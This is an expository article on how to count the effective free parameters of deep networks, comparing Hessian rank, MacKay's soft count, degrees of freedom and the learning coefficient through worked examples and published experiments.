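# Measuring the Effective Number of Free Parameters in Deep Nonlinear Networks

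## What is a free parameter in a neural network?

The effective number of free parameters of a neural network is the number of parameters, or the amount of information in them, that the network needs to behave as it does. It is usually far smaller than the network's total number of parameters. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use such counts to compare models, predict how well a model will do on new data, and judge how far a network can shrink. Some also hope to use them to learn how long an explanation of the network would have to be. Several competing counts exist, and they can differ for the same network.

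### Networks, losses and bits

A neural network is a function whose parameters are adjustable numbers called weights and biases. The number of parameters is written d, and the largest networks have trillions, according to *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026). The function is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes Wx + b from a matrix of weights W and a list of biases b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to every entry of the result. Each entry of a layer's output is called a neuron. A standard nonlinear function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

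Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that is large when the outputs are bad. Gradient descent does this in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. For a network that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the answer that occurred. With base-2 logarithms, this is also an average code length in bits, because a code built on the network's probabilities uses −log₂ p bits for an outcome of probability p. For example, an outcome of probability 1/8 takes three bits.

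The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the waste in such a code. If the data follow a distribution q and the code assumes p, the average number of extra bits per outcome is

D(q‖p) = E_q[log₂(q(x)/p(x))].

Someone who encodes fair coin tosses as if heads had probability 3/4 wastes about 0.21 bits per toss. The average log loss is the KL divergence plus the entropy of the data. Since the parameters don't affect the entropy, lowering the log loss also lowers the KL divergence.

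Two matrices describe what happens when trained parameters move a little. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L,

Hᵢⱼ = ∂²L / ∂wᵢ∂wⱼ,

and it says how steeply the loss curves in each direction. The Fisher information matrix,

F(w) = E[∇log p_w · (∇log p_w)ᵀ],

measures how sharply the predictions respond to the same movement, as *Dead Directions* (2026) puts it. At a perfect fit the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian of the log loss. For a network with squared-error loss, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, write out both matrices at a perfect fit. Up to a constant, each entry is the product of two derivatives of the network's output, averaged over the inputs. So if a change of parameters alters no output on any input, both matrices assign it zero.

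### Two weights that do the work of one

The smallest useful example is a network with two weights and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = w₂·w₁·x.

The weight settings (w₁, w₂) = (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−3, −2) all give the output 6x. They fit every data set equally well, because the output depends only on the product w₁w₂.

Suppose the true relationship is y = 6x plus noise of variance 1, and the inputs have mean square 1. The loss then exceeds its minimum by ½(w₂w₁ − 6)². At w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, the Hessian has rows (9, 6) and (6, 4). Its eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 13 and 0. The flat direction is (2, −3), so raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by one percent each leaves the loss unchanged to second order, and the loss constrains only one direction even though there are two parameters.

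A network can have a free direction without having a weight that can simply be deleted. Setting either w₁ or w₂ to zero destroys the function, because the redundancy lies in a combination of the two. Removing it requires first rewriting the network, for instance by fixing w₁ = 1 and letting w₂ equal the whole product. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, found the same thing in trained nonlinear networks. They trained "student" networks of increasing width to imitate a "teacher" network of fixed width, and counted how many directions of high curvature they needed to recover a student's performance to a chosen tolerance. Each added neuron had 21 parameters, but it increased this count by 10.8 up to the teacher's width and by only 1.7 beyond it. Pruning methods, which delete individual weights or neurons, had to keep more parameters as the students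 grew wider, even beyond the teacher's width. The researchers infer that the redundancy is spread over many weights at once.

Large networks used in practice have redundancy similar to that of the two-weight network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that, for a linear network W₂W₁x with hidden width h, any invertible h × h matrix g gives an equivalent network with weights W₂g⁻¹ and gW₁. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, contain such products in their attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) points out that a head's value and output matrices affect the result only through their product. The number of free directions in each head is therefore the square of its width, or 16,384 for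 a head of width 128.

### Where degeneracy comes from

A network is degenerate when some changes to its parameters have little or no effect on its loss or outputs. ReLU networks have several sources of degeneracy besides products of matrices.

A dead neuron never receives a positive input, so its output is always zero. Zhao and colleagues give a minimal example in which the neuron ReLU(ax + b) computes the zero function at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1). When a = 0, any bias at or below zero gives the same result, and the weight multiplying the neuron's output can take any value. Similarly, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) includes this case in a catalogue of function-preserving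 changes for networks with one hidden layer.

Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the network's function. A layer of ten neurons has 10! = 3,628,800 orderings, but these are generally isolated points in weight space, so they provide no way to vary the weights continuously without changing the function. But if two neurons have identical incoming weights and feed a single output with weights a₁ and a₂, only the sum a₁ + a₂ affects the function, so one weight can increase while the other decreases by the same amount. If the sum is zero, the neurons cancel, and their shared incoming weights can also vary freely together.

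Rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for every positive c. Double the weights and bias going into a neuron, halve the weights coming out, and nothing changes. This is the freedom of the two-weight network again, restricted to positive factors. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, worked out what rescaling and reordering are worth. Their yardstick is the covering number: how many functions one must list so that every function the architecture can compute, with weights of bounded size, lies within ε of something on the list. For H hidden neurons and G possible reorderings, the logarithm of their upper bound is

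(d − H)·log(1/ε) − log G + constant.

Rescaling lowers the factor that multiplies log(1/ε) by one for each hidden neuron, while reordering only subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on ε. A network with 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 1,201 parameters, and rescaling reduces the factor to 1,101.

That is a reduction of only about 8 percent. Deng and colleagues also prove that, among a broad class of smooth maps, rescaling and reordering are the only ones that preserve the function everywhere in parameter space. Individual settings of the weights can still have extra freedom, for example when a neuron is dead. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) studied this extra freedom at random initialization. Its experiments indicate that the chance of having none falls towards zero as depth grows and rises towards one as width and input dimension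 grow. So if a trained network's effective number of parameters is a small fraction of d, the universal symmetries of ReLU layers cannot be the main reason. The explanation has to come from the particular weights that training found, or from the data.

Whether a change to the weights affects the loss depends on the data. For example, if f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₁ always equals x₂ in the data set, only the sum w₁ + w₂ affects the loss. Bushnaq and colleagues generalize this to hidden layers. For each direction in which a layer's activations are zero on every input, one combination of weights per neuron in the next layer can change without affecting the loss.

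Language models provide a concrete example. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and stores a row of input weights for each token in its vocabulary. If a token never occurs in the training text, its row gets no signal from the loss. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, note that in models with separate input and output weights, the row is then affected only by weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights towards zero. They confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in the 128,256-token vocabulary of Llama 3 8B, and typically found that between 0.1 and 1 percent of a vocabulary was under-trained. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that such "glitch tokens" persist in current models, including GPT-6. Its average rate over ten models, 14.88 percent, is much higher, but it counts every token that a model fails to repeat, spell or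 measure correctly, and many of those did occur in training.

Rescaling a network preserves its function on every possible input, whereas moving along an untested direction, such as changing the row for an unseen token, changes the network's output when that token appears. "Free" here therefore means free with respect to a data distribution.

Whether a parameter counts as free also depends on a tolerance. Matveev and colleagues argue that exact symmetry is too narrow a notion for trained networks, because a direction in parameter space can matter only slightly without being completely redundant. The choice of loss matters too. Two networks can have the same average loss but make different mistakes, so Bushnaq and colleagues replace the training loss with a "behavioral loss", the squared difference between a changed network's outputs and the original's. The effective number of parameters is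 therefore defined only for a given loss, dataset and tolerance.

### Four meanings of "effective number"

The "number of free parameters" in a neural network can refer to four quantities. The first is the number of constrained directions, which is the rank of the Hessian or of the Fisher matrix. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) relates this rank to an older measure by David MacKay, which counts each weakly curved direction as only a fraction and so never exceeds the rank. The second is the learning coefficient λ, an exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the tolerance tightens. Researchers interpret 2λ as a dimension. The third is description length, the number of bits in a message that states the model and then the data encoded using the model. The fourth is the size of an explanation, which is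 how much a person or a program would have to write down to account for what the network does.

In a regular model, the kind that classical statistics assumes, counting parameters by directions, volume or bits gives the same number, d. A model is regular if different parameter values always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is invertible. The one-weight model f(x) = wx is regular, and so is linear regression on d inputs if no input is a linear combination of the others.

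At the best parameters, the Hessian H equals the Fisher matrix, which is invertible, so its rank is d and every direction is constrained. Moving the parameters by a small vector δ from the optimum therefore raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε and volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ is d/2.

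To count the bits needed, suppose there are n data points. An error of size δ in the parameters lengthens the code for the data by an amount of order nδ². Once δ is around 1/√n, this added length is a constant, and further precision shortens the code very little. Stating one parameter to precision 1/√n takes log₂√n = ½log₂ n bits, so stating all d parameters takes about (d/2)·log₂ n. With a million data points, that is roughly ten bits per parameter. Levine derives the same term with a Bayesian argument. After n observations, the plausible parameters occupy a ball of radius about 1/√n, whose volume is of order n^(−d/2), and the negative logarithm of that volume gives (d/2)·log n.

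For f(x) = w₂·w₁·x, this formula would count twenty bits for the two weights, although ten are enough for their product. The formula does not apply because the model is not regular. According to *The Loss Kernel* (2025), neural networks of virtually any architecture are not regular either. Murfet and colleagues prove this for ReLU networks. At any setting where a hidden neuron has a nonzero weight or bias, rescaling that neuron makes the Fisher matrix non-invertible. If the fit is also perfect, the Hessian is non-invertible too, so classical formulas that divide by its determinant would divide by zero.

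The measures can agree even when the model is not regular. When the true product is 6, the best parameters of the two-weight network form a smooth curve, and every measure gives one effective parameter. When the true product is 0, the best parameters are the two axes, w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0, which cross at the origin. The Hessian is zero at the origin, so the count of constrained directions there is also zero. But the origin is still constrained, because moving both weights at once changes the output, and the learning coefficient there is ½.

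| | Regular model | f = w₂w₁x, true product 6 | f = w₂w₁x, true product 0, at the origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained directions | d | 1 | 0 |
| Learning coefficient λ | d/2 | ½ | ½ |
| Bits to state the model, leading term | (d/2)·log₂ n | ½·log₂ n | ½·log₂ n |

The bottom row follows from a result in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which constructs a code for non-regular models in which λ replaces d/2.

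The table has no row for the size of an explanation because, even in a regular model, d does not determine it. Imagine a linear regression with a thousand inputs whose true coefficients are 1, 2, 3, ..., 1,000. The data constrain a thousand directions, λ is 500 and encoding the parameters takes 500·log₂ n bits, but the rule "coefficient k equals k" explains all the coefficients. If the coefficients were arbitrary, these three measures would be the same, but the explanation would be a list of a thousand numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues nevertheless conjecture that, for a neural network, a description with no redundancy that is accurate up to a chosen noise level would need 2λ parameters, with λ taken at that noise level and for the behavioral loss. Levine poses a related open problem, which is whether the exact solutions with the smallest λ, in a small network that adds numbers modulo p, have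 to use a mechanism that a person can read from the weights.

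## How many parameter directions does the training data constrain?

One way to count the constrained directions is to use the rank of the Hessian, the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. In *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann use a simple case to justify treating this rank as an effective number of parameters. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic in d parameters and its Hessian has rank r. If we rotate the coordinates to align with the eigenvectors, the loss depends on only r of the new coordinates, and the other d − r have no effect. Any smooth loss is approximately quadratic near a minimum, so the argument carries over to small changes in the parameters.

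For half the squared error, summed over the data, the Hessian has two parts:

H = JᵀJ + Σᵢ eᵢ∇²fᵢ.

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter, eᵢ is the error on output i, and ∇²fᵢ is the matrix of that output's second derivatives. At a perfect fit the errors are zero, so only JᵀJ remains. J has one row per example and output, and the rank of JᵀJ cannot exceed the number of rows. A network with a million parameters and one output that fits 1,000 examples perfectly therefore has at least 999,000 directions of zero curvature, whatever its architecture.

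When data are plentiful, that bound exceeds d and is useless, but the architecture also limits the rank. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of M active neurons, r independent inputs, K outputs and no biases, Singh and colleagues prove, under a mild condition on the data, that the rank at a perfect fit is at most rM + KM − M. The network has rM + KM weights, so the bound excludes M directions, one per hidden neuron, which is the number that rescaling leaves free. They call the bound pessimistic, and the exact ranks they derive for deep linear networks are much lower.

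Computing a rank also requires deciding which eigenvalues count as zero. In a network with tanh neurons (tanh is a smooth nonlinear function) on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Singh and colleagues found many eigenvalues that were tiny but not zero, so counting every eigenvalue above machine precision inflated the rank. In *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) expect the Hessian of a trained network to have full rank almost certainly, with most of its eigenvalues close to zero. A strict count would then return d, the full parameter count that the rank was meant to improve on.

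### MacKay's soft count

One remedy is to count each direction as a fraction:

N = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α).

The μᵢ are the curvatures of the loss without any regularizer, and α is the strength of a penalty ½α‖w‖² on the weights. A direction with curvature 99α adds 0.99 to the sum, one with curvature α adds 0.5, and one with curvature α/99 adds 0.01. As α shrinks towards zero, N approaches the rank. Stephen Gull first used the sum in a Bayesian setting in 1989, to reconstruct images. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992, according to the history in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020).

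The fraction has a Bayesian meaning. The penalty corresponds to a belief, held before seeing any data, that each weight comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance 1/α. If the log loss over the whole data set has curvature μ in some direction, the data shrink the variance in that direction to 1/(μ + α). The share of the original variance that has gone is

1 − α/(μ + α) = μ/(μ + α).

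The soft count is the sum of these shares. For linear models with d parameters and n data points, where d > n, Maddox and colleagues prove that the variance keeps its original value in d − n directions, so those directions add nothing to the count.

μ is the curvature of the total loss, which sums over examples, so it grows with the data while α stays fixed. If α is 1, a direction with an average curvature of 0.001 per example counts as 0.5 of a parameter after 1,000 examples and 0.99 after 100,000. More data can therefore constrain a weakly curved direction, unlike a direction that no amount of data would constrain.

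### Effective degrees of freedom

Statisticians arrived at the same sum by looking at predictions instead of parameters. Keep the inputs fixed, suppose that each target yᵢ contains independent noise of variance σ², and let ŷᵢ be the fitted prediction for it. The effective degrees of freedom are

df = (1/σ²) Σᵢ Cov(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

A model that ignores the targets has zero degrees of freedom, and a model that reproduces every target has n. Ordinary linear regression on d independent inputs has d degrees of freedom, provided there are at least d data points.

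Ridge regression is linear regression with MacKay's penalty. It minimizes ½‖y − Xw‖² + ½α‖w‖², where X holds the inputs, one row per example. Setting the gradient to zero gives

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

so the predictions are ŷ = Sy, with S = X(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀ. Each prediction is a weighted sum of all the targets, and the noise in one target is independent of the noise in the others. The covariance of ŷᵢ with its own target is therefore σ²Sᵢᵢ, and the degrees of freedom are the trace of S, the sum of its diagonal entries. A trace stays the same when the last matrix in a product moves to the front, so

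df = trace[(XᵀX + αI)⁻¹XᵀX] = Σᵢ μᵢ/(μᵢ + α),

because XᵀX is the Hessian of the unpenalized loss and the μᵢ are its eigenvalues. With two inputs, curvatures of 9 and 1, and α = 1, ridge regression has 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.4 degrees of freedom.

A model's training error is lower than its error on fresh targets because the model has fit some of the noise. The effective number of parameters, df, can be used to estimate this gap. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Jojic, 2016) extends a result of the statistician Bradley Efron to show that, for classifiers, the expected gap is approximately 2df when the error is twice the log loss summed over the data. The Akaike information criterion, a standard formula for choosing between models, uses the parameter count in place of df.

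For a nonlinear network the two definitions agree only approximately. At a minimum of the penalized squared error, a small change dy in the targets moves the predictions by

dŷ = J(H + αI)⁻¹Jᵀdy.

The trace of this matrix equals MacKay's sum if H = JᵀJ, which holds when the errors are negligible or the network is nearly linear in its weights. The formula also assumes that training on the new targets ends at a neighbouring minimum. Training from scratch could end far from the old minimum, and then the curvature there has little to do with how the predictions change.

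### Same function, different soft count

The two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x shows a more basic problem. Suppose the true product is 1 instead of 6, with everything else as before. At any perfect fit the Hessian still has rank 1, and its nonzero eigenvalue is w₁² + w₂².

| Weights | Function | Hessian rank | Nonzero eigenvalue | Soft count, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | x | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
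| (10, 0.1) | x | 1 | 100.01 | 0.99 |

The network computes the same function at both settings. A thousand such pairs, each with its own input, could have a soft count anywhere from 667 to almost 1,000 with no change in their outputs. ReLU networks have the same freedom in every hidden neuron.

The rank does not have this problem, because a smooth, invertible change of coordinates at a minimum alters the size of the eigenvalues but not the number that are zero. Counting only the eigenvalues above a cut-off brings the problem back. With a cut-off of 50, the network has no constrained directions at (1, 1) and one at (10, 0.1). The effective degrees of freedom are also unaffected. They equal 1 everywhere along the curve of solutions, because least squares without a penalty always finds the same best slope.

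If training includes the penalty, the ambiguity shrinks, because among all weights with product 1 the penalty is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The ambiguity matters most when someone picks α afterwards and applies the formula to a network trained without the penalty. Maddox and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling changes their count, and respond by comparing only models with the same parameterization. But (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are settings of the same network, so they also share a parameterization. The comparison requires training to leave the weights at similar scales every time, and a fixed architecture alone doesn't guarantee that.

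### The 2020 revival of MacKay's count

Maddox, Benton and Wilson wanted to explain double descent. As a model grows, its test error often falls, rises around the size at which the model can first fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. The second fall is puzzling if more parameters make a model more complex.

They trained versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, at different widths on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. For each network, they computed the soft count (MacKay's sum) from the 100 largest Hessian eigenvalues, using only the training data. Once the networks were wide enough to bring the training loss near zero, the soft count and the test loss both fell as width increased. They then varied width and depth together in a convolutional network. Among networks with near-zero training loss, wide, shallow ones had high soft counts and high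 test losses, while deeper ones had lower values of both. Networks with equal parameter counts could differ widely in both. They recommended choosing the model with the lower soft count when two models have the same training loss.

A separate experiment tested whether the flat directions are free. The team trained a network with 2,181 parameters, small enough that they could compute every eigenvector, to separate two classes of points in a plane. They then moved the weights by about 10, half the length of the weight vector, in a random combination of the 500 flattest directions. The classifier labelled every point as before, but a step of only 0.1 along the three steepest directions visibly moved the boundary between the classes. They also took a convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, trained on CIFAR-10 (ten classes of photographs), and moved its weights in random directions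 that avoided the top 200 eigenvectors. The network's labels stayed the same for more than 99 percent of both training and test images.

This is good evidence that most of the parameter space around a trained network is nearly flat, but weaker evidence that only 200 directions matter in the larger network. A random step is spread over about 61,800 directions, so the change in loss depends on their average curvature, and several hundred moderately curved directions could go undetected. Comparing predicted labels is also an insensitive test, because a network's probabilities can change a good deal before the most probable label changes.

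The double-descent result has a similar gap. Maddox and colleagues sum over only the 100 largest eigenvalues, and each contributes at most 1, so the total cannot exceed 100 however wide the network is. They leave out the rest because most are close to zero, but many small contributions can add up. Ten million directions with curvatures of one ten-thousandth of α would add about 1,000 to the full sum. The published curve therefore describes only the largest eigenvalues, which may be the ones that predict test error, and isn't an estimate of how many directions the data constrain.

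Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) raise a different objection in *A U-turn on Double Descent*. MacKay's count comes from linear regression, where double descent also occurs, and they point out that the count does not fall there once the parameters outnumber the data points. For fixed α, the soft count cannot fall as inputs are added. Adding an input column x changes XXᵀ to XXᵀ + xxᵀ, which cannot lower any eigenvalue, and XᵀX has the same nonzero eigenvalues as XXᵀ. Yet Maddox and colleagues had reported a linear example, with 200 data points and a growing number of random inputs, in which the count rose and fell with the test error. For the count to fall, something else must change along with the number of inputs, such as the scaling of the inputs, the loss or α.

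The alternative that Curth and colleagues propose separates training inputs from new ones. Many methods, including ridge regression, predict with a weighted sum of the training targets, and s(x) denotes the vector of weights for input x. Their count over any m inputs is

p = (n/m) Σⱼ ‖s(xⱼ)‖².

Predicting with the average of the k nearest training points gives n/k effective parameters. With n = 1,000 and k = 5, that is 200, although the method fits no parameters. For ridge regression evaluated on its training inputs, the formula gives the sum of the squared fractions, (μ/(μ + α))², so the example with 1.4 degrees of freedom has 1.06 effective parameters. The two definitions give the same number for ordinary regression.

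A linear method that fits its training data exactly always has an effective parameter count of n on the training inputs, because each prediction equals its own target. On new inputs the count can be lower. Curth and colleagues repeated well-known double-descent experiments with regression, decision trees and boosting, mostly on 10,000 MNIST images. The count on new inputs stopped rising where the second descent began. When they plotted test error against this count, the double descent became a single U-shaped curve. Two models that fit the same data perfectly can therefore have different effective parameter counts on new inputs.

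### Measuring degrees of freedom by retraining

A network has no fixed matrix S whose trace we could compute directly, but we can estimate the equivalent quantity by changing the training labels slightly, retraining, and measuring how far the predictions move with the labels. Gao and Jojic add random noise b, scaled by ε = 10⁻⁵, to the labels and retrain from the same random seed. They then multiply the change in each prediction by the corresponding entry of b, divide by ε, and add up the results. Because the noise values are independent, the influence of one label on another's prediction averages out, and the sum equals the trace on average. One perturbed copy was accurate enough for them, so the method needs only one extra training run.

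Gao and Jojic's smallest test was a network with nine parameters trained on XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Every trained version had four degrees of freedom. XOR has four distinct inputs, and any model that can give each of them its own average label has exactly four degrees of freedom, however many weights it has. This is a simpler explanation than Gao and Jojic's, which credits symmetries between the weights.

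They also trained networks of one to four hidden layers on 5,000 synthetic examples and found roughly one degree of freedom (df) for every 100 parameters. Deeper networks had fewer degrees of freedom than shallower ones with the same number of parameters. The same pattern held on 50,000 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ranking the networks by training error plus 2df gave almost the same order as cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The rank correlations were between 0.985 and 0.994. When they used the raw parameter count instead of df, the correlations were negative, from −0.67 to −0.95.

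These networks had sigmoid neurons and began with pretraining on the inputs alone. Gao and Jojic note that this starting point doesn't depend on the labels, so its derivative with respect to them is zero. The layers can learn a lot of structure during pretraining, but it adds nothing directly to the degrees of freedom, which measure how much of the fit came from the labels.

Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, found much larger values relative to the number of parameters. They studied networks with one hidden layer and a yes-or-no output. Since a binary label can't change by a small amount, they flipped a few labels at a time, refitting the network after each batch, until every label had been flipped. They then regressed the fitted probability on the label for each example and added up the slopes. In their main simulations,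 they used 200 examples with labels unrelated to the inputs and flipped 20 labels before each refit. Some of their results, averaged over 100 simulated data sets, are below.

| Inputs | Hidden neurons | Parameters | df, weight decay 0.01 | df, weight decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 binary | 2 | 9 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 binary | 10 | 41 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 binary | 10 | 61 | 15.1 | 6.5 |
| 8 binary | 10 | 101 | 124.2 | 59.3 |
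| 8 continuous | 2 | 21 | 36.1 | 26.8 |
| 8 continuous | 10 | 101 | 178.4 | 116.4 |

The rows with binary inputs fit the explanation for XOR. Two binary inputs allow 4 distinct cases and four inputs allow 16, and with weak weight decay the estimates for the larger networks come close to those limits. Eight binary inputs allow 256 cases, and a sample of 200 examples would contain about 139 distinct ones. With continuous inputs, all 200 examples differ, and the estimate rises to 178.

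A network's degrees of freedom can also exceed its parameter count d. That cannot happen in ridge regression, where the matrix S that maps labels to fitted values has rank at most d. A nonlinear model has no such limit, because refitting can move its hidden neurons to match the new labels. In the extreme case, f(x) = sin(wx) has a single parameter, yet some choice of w will produce any pattern of signs at suitably chosen points. So a network's degrees of freedom cannot always be interpreted as the number of its d parameters that are effectively in use.

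The estimates also depend on the labels. When Zhou and Landsittel drew the labels from a network of the same form instead of at random, the count rose by about 102 in their largest and least regularized setting, with 1,000 examples, ten inputs and ten hidden neurons. On a real data set of 189 births, a ten-neuron network with all eight predictors had 124.6 degrees of freedom, and one with the two predictors selected by cross-validation had 9.3. They compared these figures with a count based on the gap between training and cross-validated likelihood, which gave 270.2 for the full model, more than the number of births. They conclude that the flipping method is the more stable of the two. This seems right for networks of this size, but the method needs too many refits per estimate to be practical for large ones.

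Gao and Jojic found one degree of freedom per 100 parameters in large networks trained on thousands of examples with learnable labels. Zhou and Landsittel found 178 degrees of freedom for 101 parameters when they trained small networks on 200 examples of pure noise. These results do not contradict each other, because degrees of freedom depend on the data, architecture and training together. A ratio measured in one setup is therefore a poor guide to the ratio in another.

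*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar, 2024) avoids retraining by treating the network as linear in its weights during each training step, then adding up the steps. With squared-error loss, each step changes the prediction at x by a linear combination of the current errors on the training examples. These errors are linear in the targets, so substituting each step into the next expresses the final prediction as a linear combination of the training targets plus a term from the random starting weights. The coefficients on the targets are the s(x) that Curth and colleagues' formula requires. For a ReLU network on MNIST digits, this approximation was orders of magnitude more accurate than a single linearization around the start of training, as long as the steps were small.

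The team then trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As width grew, the count on training images kept rising. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training set exactly, the count on test images fell, and test error fell a second time. The training and test counts also diverged in two experiments on grokking, where a network fits its training data early but begins to do well on new data only much later. The divergence coincided with the late improvement.

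This is the most direct evidence that wider networks can be simpler on new inputs. However, it doesn't quite measure degrees of freedom, because the weights s(x) depend on the path that training took, which depends on the labels. The method holds this path fixed, whereas retraining on changed labels can change it. The method also needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues expect to require too much computation for extremely large networks.

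### Thresholds and flat minima

Measuring curvature requires only one trained network, which is a strong advantage for large models. How well it works depends on the shape of the spectrum. Suppose a million-parameter network had 100 eigenvalues equal to 10 and the rest equal to one billionth. The soft count would be about 100 whether α was 0.01 or 0.001. If the eigenvalues instead decay gradually, with the i-th largest equal to 1/i, the soft count is about 920 for α = 0.01 and about 6,900 for α = 0.001. Counting only the eigenvalues that are at least α gives 100 and 1,000, and the exact rank is a million.

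Maddox and colleagues describe trained networks as having a gap between a few large eigenvalues and the rest. Singh and colleagues offer partial support from small networks. Discarding the tiny eigenvalues of a ReLU network with hidden layers of 30 and 20 neurons barely changed its Hessian, and the number of eigenvalues near zero matched their formula for linear networks. But a good approximation of the Hessian depends mainly on its largest eigenvalues, so it can't show that the small ones are negligible when there are millions of them. If the eigenvalues decrease gradually towards zero without a gap, the count depends on the choice of α, and a single count means little unless α is reported with it.

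If the loss rises along a direction in which its second derivative is exactly zero, the data constrain that direction, but the Hessian does not show this and no choice of α fixes the problem. The two-weight network has such directions at the origin when the true product is 0. Moving both weights from 0 to w raises the loss by ½w⁴, so keeping the increase below 0.00005 keeps w within 0.1 of zero. This is a looser constraint than in the one-weight model f(x) = wx, where the same limit keeps w within 0.01.

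Saghir and colleagues use this argument to favour the learning coefficient, which accounts for the higher-order terms. In networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, they tracked estimates of the coefficient and the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of all the curvatures. The estimates levelled off during training while the trace kept falling. Rescaling alone can change the trace, so a falling trace does not show that the data constrain fewer directions.

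## What does the learning coefficient count that curvature misses?

The learning coefficient measures volume instead of curvature. Take a minimum of the expected log loss and a small ball around it. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point, V(ε) follows a single law as ε goes to zero:

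V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The learning coefficient λ is a positive rational number, the multiplicity m is a positive whole number, and c is a constant. Sumio Watanabe discovered this law while developing singular learning theory, the statistics of models that are not regular. Lau, Furman and colleagues adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network in *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). When m = 1, halving a small ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to pick out the smaller region.

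Four simple losses show how λ relates to the rank of the Hessian.

| Loss | Hessian rank | Low-loss region | λ | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | 2 | disc of area πε | 1 | 2 |
| (u + v)² | 1 | strip of width √(2ε) | ½ | 1 |
| u⁴ (one variable) | 0 | interval of length 2ε^(1/4) | ¼ | ½ |
| u²v² | 0 | star around the two axes | ½, with m = 2 | 1 |

The last row comes from the area of the region |uv| < δ in the square [−1, 1]², where δ = √ε. In the quarter where u and v are both positive, every v is allowed if u is below δ, which gives an area of δ. For larger u, v must stay below δ/u, and integrating δ/u from δ to 1 adds δ·log(1/δ). The area over all four quarters is 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)), which is of order √ε·log(1/ε).

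In the first two rows, 2λ equals the Hessian rank. In the other two rows, the rank is zero but the loss still rises, and λ reflects that rise.

### Why a direction can count as a fraction

If the loss is u², halving the tolerance narrows the allowed range of u by a factor of √2, which is half a bit. If the loss is u⁴, the range narrows by only 2^(1/4), a quarter of a bit. Since 2λ counts a quadratic direction as one parameter, it counts the quartic direction as half of one.

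Kurumadani (2024), in *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models*, proves a general formula of this kind. Suppose r directions change the model's log-probabilities at first order, and the other d − r change them only at order k. If every combination of those other directions has an effect at order k that the first r cannot imitate, then

λ = ½·(r + (d − r)/k).

The r ordinary directions count as one parameter each and the rest as 1/k each.

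In one of Kurumadani's examples, someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it twice and reports the number of heads. The model has two parameters. The first raises the average bias of the coins, and the second, θ, raises one coin's bias and lowers the other's by the same amount. If both coins start fair, changing θ leaves the average number of heads the same but raises the probability of two heads from ¼ to ¼ + θ². The distribution changes at second order in θ, so the loss changes only at fourth order. The Hessian has rank 1, λ is ¾, and the model has one and a half effective parameters.

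### The two-weight network at the origin

The network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x with true product 0 has excess loss ½w₁²w₂². This is the u²v² example up to a constant factor, so λ = ½ and m = 2 at the origin, where the Hessian is zero.

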